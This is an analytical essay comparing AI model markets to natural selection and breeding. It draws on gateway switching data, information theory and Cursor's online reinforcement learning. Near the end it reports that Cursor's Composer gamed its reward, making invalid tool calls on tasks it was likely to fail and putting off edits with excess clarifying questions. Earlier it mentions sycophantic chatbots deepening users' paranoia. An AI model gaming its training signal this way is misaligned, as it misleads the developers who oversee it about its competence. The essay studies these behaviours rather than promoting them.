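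*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) follows Boudry and Friederich in doubting that AI will seek domination, but warns that because people select AI for being useful and pleasing, they may get sycophantic systems, which flatter and agree with users at the cost of accuracy. The paper cites cases in which a chatbot encouraged people further into paranoia or psychosis. Domestication does not protect against this, because a system bred to please would be working as its breeders and customers intended.

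### Alchian and Penrose

Economists had much the same argument about firms in the early 1950s. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms can't really maximise profit, because they don't know what their choices will bring. The market still removes the firms that don't make a profit, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Before long everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight even though they chose it by chance.

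Edith Penrose objected in 1952 to comparing competition among firms with natural selection, because people run firms deliberately. She argued that treating an invention as a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, when the obvious explanation is that somebody was trying to solve a problem. She added that firms change their environment to suit themselves, and that competition depends on people wanting profits. Alchian replied that he had used the comparison with biology only to explain his theory, which did not depend on it.

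Penrose's objection applies even more strongly to AI than to the firms she had in mind. The companies that allegedly distilled Claude could choose which abilities they wanted, which no organism can do with its genes, and Anthropic tried to change the environment by calling for export controls. A theory that treated new models as random variations would fail to explain most of the differences between them.

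But a developer can have a purpose without knowing whether it has succeeded. With long-horizon competence, developers find out only well after release, and until then they are much like Alchian's travellers. Some will have built better planners than others, partly by accident, and if the market eventually rewards those developers, an onlooker may credit them with foresight.

In Alchian's theory, a firm also needs only a positive profit to survive, which may be much less than the highest possible profit. An AI developer with patient investors may not need even that for several years, so its poorer models can stay on sale long after a strict market would have removed them.

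### What breeders miss

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on the main limit of breeding: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders also get traits correlated with the ones they select. When poultry breeders selected the individual hens that laid the most eggs, they also got aggressive birds that injured their cagemates. The geneticist William Muir reported in 1996 that selecting whole cages by their combined output reversed this within a few generations. The breeders wanted eggs in both cases but measured egg production differently.

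Müller and colleagues apply the same limit to AI in their reply. Developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 100,000 jobs on average. A developer that tests it on 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. Customers who then give it ten million jobs should expect about a hundred.

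Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, since nobody who bred dogs before modern genetics understood what was happening inside them. This is true but not very reassuring, because he and Friederich also mention that potato breeders, who lacked the same understanding, often ended up with poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again. Breeders could discard a bad potato variety, but a firm that has used a flawed agent for its purchasing for two years may find the damage harder to undo.

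Boudry, citing the writer Will Rinehart, also reports that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He takes this as domestication working as it should. The scores are good evidence that developers can select for what the tests measure, but much weaker evidence of how models behave outside them.

Müller and colleagues also object that AI has no single breeder. A developer may select for obedience, while a social platform using its model selects for engagement and a criminal selects for the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that domestication has normally involved thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this variety makes it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish.

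He is right where tastes differ, as they do about tone or style. Where buyers all want the same thing, having many breeders gives no protection. Show judges rewarded flat faces in bulldogs, breeders competed to supply them, and many of the dogs now struggle to breathe, which probably no breeder wanted.

Rival developers can get stuck in the same way. Suppose two companies can each spend two more months testing a model or release it now. If both test, each earns $5 billion. If only one releases early, it earns $7 billion and the other earns $2 billion. If both release early, trust in the industry falls and each earns $4 billion. Each company does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both earn $4 billion instead of $5 billion. Boudry and Friederich grant that competition can produce results nobody intended, but they doubt that selfish AI would be among them. Customers could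 change the outcome by paying more for the tested model, if they could tell which one it was.

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder sets out to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best. He thought King Charles's spaniel had changed a great deal since that king's reign without anybody planning it. AI developers select methodically, at least for the traits they test. Most of their customers select unconsciously, choosing a model for their current work with no view about what its successors should be like.

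### What this means for speed

Traits that people can see change much faster under deliberate design than under natural selection. In the wild, a useful variation has to arise by chance and then spread by reproduction. A developer that hears complaints about long-winded answers can train a terser model and move its customers to it, perhaps before many have left. In the Price equation, most of that improvement would appear in the transmission term. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research similarly argues that AI could evolve faster than living things because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and improve by design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) attempts to rewrite the standard mathematics of selection for AI systems that help design their successors.

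The commercial market is far too slow to produce Hendrycks's most alarming outcome. Boudry thinks that blind selection would take thousands of generations to produce a drive for self-preservation, and a developer that released a new version every month would need more than 80 years to get through one thousand. Hendrycks imagines many generations passing within minutes, but only systems that copied and altered themselves without waiting for a release could approach that rate.

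Deliberate selection has the least advantage over natural selection when results come late, because a breeder has to wait for them too. Dairy farming was an extreme case. Bulls give no milk, so for decades farmers judged them by the milk their daughters gave, which took about five years. This worked because farmers recorded each cow's yield and parentage, and because frozen semen kept a bull available for breeding until his results were in. From about 2009, DNA tests let farmers estimate a calf's merit soon after birth, but those estimates relied on decades of earlier records.

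A developer could likewise keep the weights of old models until customers' long projects had finished, and then build on the models that did well. It would need to know which version worked on each project and how the project turned out. Customers hold most of that information and have little reason to share it.

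## How fast do buyers drop one model for another?

AI buyers seldom stay with one model for as long as five months. Most of the evidence comes from model gateways, services that pass customers' requests on to models from many developers. The company running a gateway knows which model handled each request, so it can follow a customer from one developer to the next, while the developers can see only that the customer has left.

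### What gateway traffic shows

Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs an AI gateway that carries more than 100 trillion tokens a month. It began publishing monthly figures in May 2026 with the *AI Gateway Production Index*, which covered seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams.

Clubic, a French technology site, reports from the November 2026 edition that a model's use peaks within a month of release and that its half-life is about six weeks. Within a month of the peak, three in four of the model's teams have switched to another. Of those teams, four in five pick a newer version and six in ten change developer. These figures imply that a month after a model's peak, about 45% of its teams use a different developer's model and another 30% use a different model from the same developer.

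A six-week half-life and a three-quarters loss in one month can't describe the same quantity, because losing three quarters in a month implies a half-life of about two weeks. The half-life probably measures how much a model is used, while the other figure measures which model a team prefers. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026), older models keep some work after teams adopt a newer one, but less than before. In October 2026, about 20% of teams still used Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model that Anthropic had released a year earlier.

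Databricks, a data storage and analysis company, runs a gateway used by more than 10,000 organisations. Between late September and early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly rose there from 7.2% to 38% of the tokens that customers sent to proprietary models, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private. Claude Fable 5.1, a more expensive model, fell from 5.5% to 0.6%. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), a summary of another site's article. Language models wrote the summary, and Le Fil IA published it before any person had read it. Its other numbers agree with those in Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), by a named reporter, so the Opus figure is plausible but unconfirmed.

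If the summary is right, Opus 5.5 had a fitness of 5.3 over the six weeks and Fable 5.1 had 0.11. But Opus 5.5 went on sale only on 22 September, and any successful launch starts from almost nothing, so the ratio looks large.

In a 2025 study with the investment firm a16z, OpenRouter, a gateway popular with independent programmers, grouped users by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many were still using it later. Most groups shrank quickly, but a few early ones shrank much less. About 40% of the users who first tried Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using that model five months later. The study's explanation is that these users had a problem no earlier model could solve, built their software around the first one that could, and then had little reason to look further.

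The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, puts five-month retention for AI models between the high single digits and about 40%, compared with roughly 90% for business software. A steady six-week half-life would mean 8% retention after five months, the bottom of his range, while the top implies a half-life of nearly four months. The six-week figure therefore seems to fit ordinary gateway customers, while the minority who have built something around a model leave two to three times more slowly.

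### Adding a model without dropping the old one

Much of this switching is partial. Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, found in a 2025 study of OpenRouter data that apps commonly use several models at once. He also found that new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks, and that some releases mainly draw usage from rival models while others mainly add new usage.

Later surveys and traffic data show the same pattern. In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, 81% of the large companies surveyed were testing or already relying on models from at least three families. In the previous survey, less than a year before, the figure was 68%. On Vercel's gateway, the heaviest workloads use more than 30 models on average.

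Le Monde Informatique reports that 64% of companies on Databricks' gateway had used only one provider in July 2026, and that 28% had by 2 November. However, Databricks counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, so trying a second provider once permanently removes a company from the one-provider group. A company that had always alternated weekly between two providers would have counted as using one in the first week and two in the second. Some of the fall would therefore have happened even if no company had changed its habits.

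For buyers who split their work among models, switching is best measured by how much of that work they move. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026. Three in four of those teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months, and three in five changed at least a quarter.

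A new model can also gain share by attracting new work rather than taking it from older models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and by the last week of the month it handled 82% of all Kimi tokens. Yet volume on older Kimi models fell only slightly, because most of K3's work was new to the family. Vercel also reports that 81% of July's tokens ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. That figure shows how quickly the mix of models in use changes, but it overstates how many customers dropped an older model. The gateway's volume doubled between May and July, so a model with steady traffic would have lost half its share without losing any customers.

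Conversely, steady traffic can hide a change of customers. Export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks in June. When it came back on 1 July, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Most of the teams that had used it before June did not come back.

### Leaders and retirements

The most capable model is replaced at a similar pace. The research group Epoch AI has counted 17 changes at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks. Tunguz puts the average leading model's stay at 41 days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence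 Index, in November 2026.

Most buyers don't follow the leader from model to model, although these intervals are very close to Vercel's six weeks. Tunguz calculates in *Model Release Exhaustion* that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter run on models below the state of the art. He also counts about 20 new models a month from the major developers, and buyers of cheap models have as many new ones to try as buyers of the best.

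According to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*, Databricks' engineers tested models on their company's code in the summer of 2026. They found the Chinese model GLM 5.2 statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8 at a lower cost per task, and planned to make it a daily tool. Le Fil IA reports that they later declined to move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 because the improvement didn't justify the price, and then made Opus 5.5 their default in Anthropic's coding tool. Other companies have left a developer entirely, including Lindy, which makes an AI assistant and dropped Claude for DeepSeek.

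Developers also force customers to move by withdrawing old versions. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (AI Central, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, about a year after releasing it. Anthropic promises customers 60 days' notice of any withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and set 23 October as the shutdown date for older GPT-4 versions that businesses were still using. AI Central also cites an estimate that a model's working life has shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12 months.

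With a six-week half-life, a model's use would fall to about a four-hundredth of its peak within a year, so most customers would leave before the model was withdrawn. Those who remain are mainly customers who had settled on the model, perhaps because a long project depended on it. Withdrawal therefore most affects the customers who know the model best, and it gives them a reason to switch unrelated to how well the model was working.

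Some customers change model versions without choosing to. According to AI Central, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, uses names such as Sol, Terra and Luna for levels of capability, and it can replace the model behind a name. An analyst who tracks names would record no switch, and the change would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation.

### Buyers who find it harder to leave

Gateways are designed to make switching models easy, and on Vercel's it requires changing only one line of code. A company that plans to stay with one developer has less reason to use a gateway, so gateway customers are probably among the quickest to switch. Clubic makes the same point about the Vercel report. The companies publishing these figures also sell the switching tools, so they benefit when buyers switch often.

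Survey data suggest a slower rate. In Vercel's *State of AI* survey, 60% of respondents, all people building with AI, had changed provider in the previous six months. If they left at a steady rate, that is about 14% a month, compared with the roughly 45% of customers who are with another developer a month after a model's peak. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey covers providers at any time, while the traffic figure starts when a model has the most customers to lose. Most buyers probably switch more slowly than the survey's respondents, since they think about providers less than people who build AI products do.

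Most people who use chatbots aren't developers. They pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, rarely see side-by-side comparisons, and find it easier to open their usual app than to try a new one. Stored memory also discourages switching. ChatGPT has saved notes about its users since 2024, and since 2025 it has also been able to draw on their past conversations. Someone who leaves has to explain their job, family or half-finished novel again, and the longer they have stayed, the more they have to explain.

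Habits like these can be very strong. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2016 that only about 3% of people switched their current account in a year, although other banks often offered better terms. A chatbot is much easier to leave than a bank, and a person can use two at once, so people surely switch chatbots more often. But some consumers resist even a change of version from the same developer. When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in 2025, user complaints made it reverse the decision for six months.

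Large companies have other reasons to stay. They may have agreed to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount, and a new supplier may have to pass a security review. Their software depends on details of a model's output. AI Central points out that two models with identical test scores can write differently enough to break a program that reads their answers or change the tone of a service that customers use. a16z found in its survey that the first developer to win a kind of work had an advantage in keeping it, even though most of the companies used several developers.

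How much these slower buyers matter depends on whether one counts customers or money. Ramp issues company cards and handles payments for American businesses, so it records what they pay rather than which model they call. In Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall.

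If the businesses in that top 1% are like the gateways' customers, the gateway figures may describe most of the spending but only a few of the buyers. They may be alike, since Ramp finds that most of the top 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Such companies usually have engineers who can test a new model in an afternoon. But companies that spend that much are also the most likely to negotiate long contracts directly with a developer, in which case their spending may move much less than gateway traffic does.

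Concentration also makes luck more important. If a few hundred similar companies provide most of a model's revenue, a handful of their decisions can change its share a lot, and some of those decisions will depend on a discount or a personal contact. Gardner's distinction between realised and expected fitness therefore matters more here than in a market with millions of independent buyers.

### Versions and developers

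Developers' market shares change much more slowly than those of their models, at least when measured by spending. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Claude Fable 5 fell from 13.2% of spending on Vercel's gateway to 4.9% between July and August 2026, and nine in ten of the teams using it cut back. More of those teams moved to Claude Opus 5 than to any other model, and Opus 5 rose to 22.5%. Anthropic, which makes both, went from 65.1% to 64%. Fable 5's fitness (its final share divided by its initial share) was 0.37 over that month, and Anthropic's was 0.98.

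Customers switching between developers partly cancel each other out. If 45% of one developer's teams leave for a rival and a similar number of the rival's teams switch to that developer, neither gains share. The four largest developers together took at least 93% of spending on Vercel's gateway in each of the seven months up to June 2026, and 89% in July.

Shares of tokens move much faster. On the same gateway, Google's share fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Vercel traces most of the change to consumer-facing work such as personal assistants. The companies that built those assistants chose the models, so users may never have known about the switch. DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved because its tokens are so cheap.

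Sources disagree about which developer is gaining, partly because their samples differ. According to Le Fil IA's summary of the Databricks figures, Anthropic regained the lead from OpenAI after the release of Opus 5.5. The Databricks index covers large organisations and counts tokens, and its chart of proprietary models leaves out open-weight ones. Ramp's data show OpenAI growing slightly faster, with business spending on its tokens up 2.1% in October and spending on Anthropic's up 0.5%. Ramp counts what its American customers paid, while Vercel and Databricks value tokens at each developer's published price, so their figures don't reflect private discounts.

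Vercel's gateway shows the biggest change. Clubic reports from the November edition that Anthropic's share of spending had halved since December, to about 32%, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to nearly 15%. But TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic took at least 61% in every month from December to August. If both are right, Anthropic lost half its share in about two months. That is possible, because OpenAI released a new flagship model in September and cut some prices sharply. But it would mean that developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic took more than half of all spending by October, even though the four largest developers had taken 89% in July. Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months as its methods change, so part of the fall may come from a change in what it counts.

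Taken at face value, the Vercel figures show OpenAI gaining on Anthropic by about 13% a month on average between December and October. In Ramp's October data, it gained 1.6%. One month is a short comparison, but the two rates differ enough that an estimate of selection between developers should always be reported with the name of its sample.

### Compared with firms and organisms

The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 11% of British businesses closed in 2023. At that rate, half of any group of businesses would close in about six years, although young firms close much faster than established ones. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found in 2015 that publicly traded American companies had a half-life of roughly a decade, and that they most often disappeared because another company bought them.

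The table sets the pace of AI models beside these rates and beside the generation times of some organisms.

| What changes | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Gut bacterium *E. coli* in ideal conditions, one generation | 20 minutes |
| Fruit fly, one generation | 2 weeks |
| A model's use on Vercel's gateway, half-life | 6 weeks |
| Laboratory mouse, one generation | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic's Opus models, from one version to the next | 10 weeks |
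| British business, half-life | 6 years |
| Human, one generation | 27 years |

The rows are only roughly comparable because a half-life is not a generation. The interval between versions is the closest match to a generation, and for Anthropic's Opus line it is about as long as a mouse generation. A model losing half its use is also a milder event than a business closing. Withdrawing a version from sale is more like a closure, and that now happens after about a year. By that measure, versions disappear perhaps six times as fast as British businesses, not the fifty times that the half-lives alone suggest.

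Market shares can also change faster than most populations evolve in the wild. The dark form of the peppered moth made up more than 90% of the moths near Liverpool in 1959, when soot still blackened the trees, and less than 20% in 1994, after the air had become cleaner. This famous case of rapid natural selection took 35 generations, at one generation a year. Google lost a similar proportion of its token share on Vercel's gateway in three months. However, the moth population was large and each moth separately risked being eaten by birds, whereas a few large customers can move a developer's share. The faster change may therefore be weaker evidence of which competitor was better.

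AI developers leave the market at a pace closer to that of ordinary firms. Inflection AI and Adept both stopped competing to build leading models in 2024, after Microsoft and Amazon, respectively, hired most of their leaders and licensed their technology. The cost of training seems to have driven them out more than any sudden loss of customers.

A three-year project would span about fifteen versions of Opus at the recent release rate, while a business with the average British risk of closing would have about a 70% chance of surviving that long. The developer will therefore probably still exist when the result arrives, but the result can affect its market share only if customers remember which developer's model they were using when the work began.

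## How much can the market teach compared with training?

When customers switch often, developers get frequent feedback, but a customer who leaves rarely explains which of the model's many habits was the reason. Information theory provides a way to measure how much information a choice can convey.

### The information in a choice

A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. A question with N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits, so that is the most that picking the best of N models can convey. If buyers picked the best of 20 models every six weeks, about the half-life of a model's use on Vercel's gateway, each choice would convey at most 4.3 bits. That is at most about 37 bits a year, roughly what a computer uses to store five letters.

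The true figure could be lower, because buyers sometimes choose by chance and a win that everybody expected conveys little information. It could also be higher, because sales figures rank all 20 models. A full ranking contains up to 61 bits, which adds up to about 530 bits a year. Lawyers may also rank models differently from programmers, so different markets could provide additional information. But even a hundred markets, each with its own full ranking, would convey at most 53,000 bits a year.

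Buyers seldom all move to one model. For a partial shift, the measure is the relative entropy between the new and old shares:

D = Σ q′ log₂(q′ / q)

where q is a model's old share and q′ its new one. The ratio q′/q is the model's fitness, so D is the average of log₂ fitness, with each model counted by its new share. It is zero if no share changes. If a model with a twentieth of the market takes all of it, D is log₂ 20, the same 4.3 bits as before.

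Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly rose from 7.2% to 38% of the tokens sent to proprietary models on Databricks' gateway. Treating all its rivals as one group gives

0.38 × log₂(0.38 / 0.072) + 0.62 × log₂(0.62 / 0.928) = 0.91 − 0.36 = 0.55 bits

so one of the fastest shifts in the gateway data conveyed about half as much information as a coin toss. Counting Fable 5.1's collapse separately raises the figure only to 0.58. The measure also depends heavily on where a model starts. A rise from 0.1% to 38% would count as 2.8 bits, although buyers would have ended up with the same opinion of the model.

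### Scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score conveys at most one bit, so a run with a million scored attempts could convey up to a million bits.

Developers seldom publish how many attempts they score in a training run, but Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published a comparable figure. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Many requests produce no suggestion. Suppose that one in ten does and that users accept a quarter of those suggestions. Each user response would then convey about 0.8 bits, for a total of 32 million bits a day. That is almost a million times what the market of 20 models would convey in a year.

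The comparison is rough because both figures are upper limits, and training falls far short of its limit. When thousands of programmers reject the same kind of bad suggestion, the model learns roughly one lesson. A score also provides less information when the result is predictable. If a model passes 99% of the time, each score provides only 0.08 bits on average.

Bits also differ in value. A single bit that decides which of two finished models a company uses can give the company everything the winner learned in training. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point about evolution by imagining a program in which many parts arise at random, others follow automatically from earlier parts, and the programmer can choose only a limited number of bits. The finished program could still have far more working parts than the programmer chose.

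Customers also communicate in ways other than leaving. One angry email about a botched invoice contains far more than 4.3 bits, and a developer that reads it may learn more from it than from a month of market shares. That information reaches the model only if people at the company act on it.

### Speed limits on evolution

Biologists have asked a similar question about species for more than sixty years. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely a set of genes would be to arise by chance. He showed that a species accumulates this information at a rate proportional to its substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better form of a gene replaces an older one. Gaining more information therefore requires more deaths or missed births among carriers of the older forms.

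Kimura estimated that animals had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, or one bit every five years. A market conveying 37 bits a year would be nearly 200 times as fast, but still very slow compared with training.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025), which criticizes Kimura's method, explains that under this method, selection creates log₂(1/p) bits when a type that starts at frequency p takes over the whole population. The same formula applies to a model that takes over a whole market.

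The physicist David MacKay summarised Kimura's limit as one bit per generation, where a generation is the time a population takes to double. If the population doubles and selection then removes half, selection picks one of every two individuals, which is one bit of information. MacKay found that this limit roughly holds when new variation comes only from mutation, but that when parents mix their genes, a species can gain information at a rate that grows with the square root of its genome size. For a genome of 100 million bits, that could mean on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

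MacKay's model assumes that each gene adds a separate amount to fitness. Worden, who argued in 1995 for a limit of about one bit with or without sex, calls that assumption absurd. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), he concedes that his own proof was not rigorous and that both results depend on the choice of model.

Developers can combine traits from different AI models, much as sexual reproduction combines genes, by merging weights or using a rival's published method with their own data. Useful traits from several lineages can then spread together. But their staff choose what to combine, usually with the help of tests, so most of the information this adds comes from them rather than from buyers.

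Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, expressed the limit in terms of offspring. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which is three bits. He estimated that mammals get about one bit per generation, shared across the whole gene pool. If one mutation gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more, carriers of the first will often outbreed carriers of the second, so the weaker advantage spreads more slowly than it would alone.

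Yudkowsky went on to calculate that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but his own simulation contradicted the result. According to a later summary on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, the likely mistake was his assumption that each death removes one harmful mutation. The individuals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove several.

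These disputes don't affect the limit on what market choices can convey, because that limit comes from counting the options and doesn't depend on how genes work. Picking one of 20 models conveys at most log₂ 20 bits, or about 4.3. Those bits have to cover price, speed, tone, accuracy and everything else buyers care about. If differences in price change a model's growth by 50% and differences in reliability change it by 1%, most of the market's information will be about price.

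### How long selection takes

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* includes a lemma (a proved intermediate result) on the speed of selection. Suppose the type with the higher growth rate starts at a fraction z of its rival's size. Let s be its advantage, meaning the difference between the two types' expected logarithmic growth per generation. Then the expected number of generations before it catches up is at least

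ln(1/z) / s

The same arithmetic gives the time in the earlier example, where lax agents started with 10% of the market and took a little over eleven years to reach half. The lemma also shows that random ups and downs cannot shorten this time on average.

A model with a large advantage gains share quickly. At the rate Opus 5.5 gained on the Databricks gateway, it would have matched all its proprietary rivals combined in a little over seven weeks. A trait that buyers hardly notice spreads much more slowly. A model with a 10% share and a 1% advantage every six weeks would take about 25 years to catch up, and the models involved would be out of use long before then.

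Luck makes small advantages even harder to detect. Over k periods, the expected gain from an advantage grows in proportion to k, while random fluctuations grow with the square root of k. Suppose chance events, such as a discount or an outage, typically change a model's relative size by 20% in a six-week period. A 1% advantage per period would then take about 400 periods, or 46 years, to produce a gain as large as the typical effect of luck.

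*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* also simulates AI systems that can spend resources on serving humans or on copying themselves. After human controls ended, selection took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations, depending on the case, to bring the population close to its long-run mix. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which the paper puts at three months to a year, so even the quickest case would take about 150 years. The paper describes its thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, and the times depend on parameters that nobody has measured.

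A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares selection with learning directly. In its model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and only one of them succeeds in any generation. Because everyone faces the same conditions, a lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run divides its choices in proportion to how often each action succeeds. A lineage that divides them differently loses growth per generation equal to the relative entropy between the true odds and its own mix of choices.

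Lo and Zhao then raised the odds of the first action succeeding from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaved in a way that suited the new odds. They counted the generations needed to recover 99% of the lost growth.

| How the population adapts | Generations | Time at ten weeks per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 28 years |
| Selection plus inherited learning | 22 | 4 years |
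| Selection, learning and a search among variants | 6.2 | 14 months |

The last column uses the recent interval between versions of Anthropic's Opus models. It assumes that in each generation, learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap and the search tries a single variant that closes up to half of that gap. Lo and Zhao chose these values for illustration, and the ranking of learning and selection depends on them. If learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation, selection alone would be faster in the long run.

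Another difference does not depend on the numbers. Selection alone could never produce the new behaviour if no individual had it at the start, because the model has no mutation. Similarly, buyers can reward a reliable AI system only after somebody has built one.

### Training on customers' responses

Cursor has combined market selection and training by using its customers as graders. This still counts as training, because they judge individual suggestions rather than choosing among models.

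Jain illustrates Tab's reward with a simplified scheme. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. Cursor's real formula also depends on the length of a suggestion and whether it leads to others.

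The method needs responses to the current model, because each update changes the model's behaviour and makes earlier responses less useful. Cursor therefore released a new version to users, collected their responses and began the next step of training, all within 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most other providers train on fixed data or paid graders' judgments and release a new model every few months.

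The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. The gain came almost entirely from making fewer suggestions, which helps programmers who find them distracting but is modest given a signal of possibly millions of bits a day.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its model for longer coding jobs. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle collects billions of tokens of user interactions and converts users' responses into rewards. Cursor then updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

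In tests that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The tests ran in Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model, so these users improved Composer without choosing it over other models.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents use tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures.

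In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which is often the right thing to do. But the reward never discouraged putting off edits, so the rate of edits would have kept falling if Cursor had not changed the formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the model, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. This is true of failures that users notice, but Cursor found the excess questions by monitoring its own statistics, and each question may have looked reasonable to the user who received it.

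Other companies can copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes a different edit. Composer's users usually respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer jobs, but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result.

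### Who sets the target

Even Cursor's model learns only partly from customers' responses. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated coding environments as the main way to train models like Composer. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model can attempt such a task thousands of times without making a customer wait.

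Customers contribute more by showing developers what to train for. Cognition, which makes the code editor Windsurf, trained a model to find bugs, and users complained that it kept reporting errors that weren't there. Looking up the definition of a variable would have shown that the code was correct, but Cognition found that the model had no efficient tool for doing this. The company built one, added it to both the product and the training setup, and trained the model again. A complaint that would fit in a sentence or two thus determined the purpose of a whole training run.

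So the market mostly sets developers' aims, through complaints, lost accounts and the kinds of work that bring in money, and training does most to fit models to those aims. But training is limited too. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that organisms can't become more complex than the environment that selects them, and that learning can speed up the transfer of information but is subject to the same limit. By this argument, the complexity of a model trained only on short coding exercises would be limited by the complexity of those exercises.

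Fast training also makes a wrong target more harmful. Lo and Zhao considered an evaluator that rewards slightly the wrong behaviour. Learning and search then quickly move a lineage towards that behaviour, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Selection on real results can still correct the population, but the smaller the error, the longer this takes.

Suppose that, in their example, the best mix is 60% but the evaluator rewards 55%. The lineage with the right behaviour would then have only about a sixteenth of the advantage it had over the original 40%. If it started as one individual in 10,000, the lemma implies it would need roughly 1,800 generations to catch up, compared with at least 114 against the original behaviour. A developer that trains towards a slightly wrong measure of long-term success could therefore keep its customers for many years before the mistake showed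 up in the market.

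## What do benchmark races reward?

Developers often train their models towards a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Customers may need months to find out how well a model does their work, but a benchmark gives a score within hours or days that anyone can use to compare models.

### From a score to an advantage

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in cooperation with Anthropic before the model's release on 9 June 2026. On release day, Artificial Analysis announced that Fable 5 ranked first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9 points, about five more than any other developer's best model. News sites put such results in their headlines, as in LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Many buyers could therefore read the ranking before using the model.

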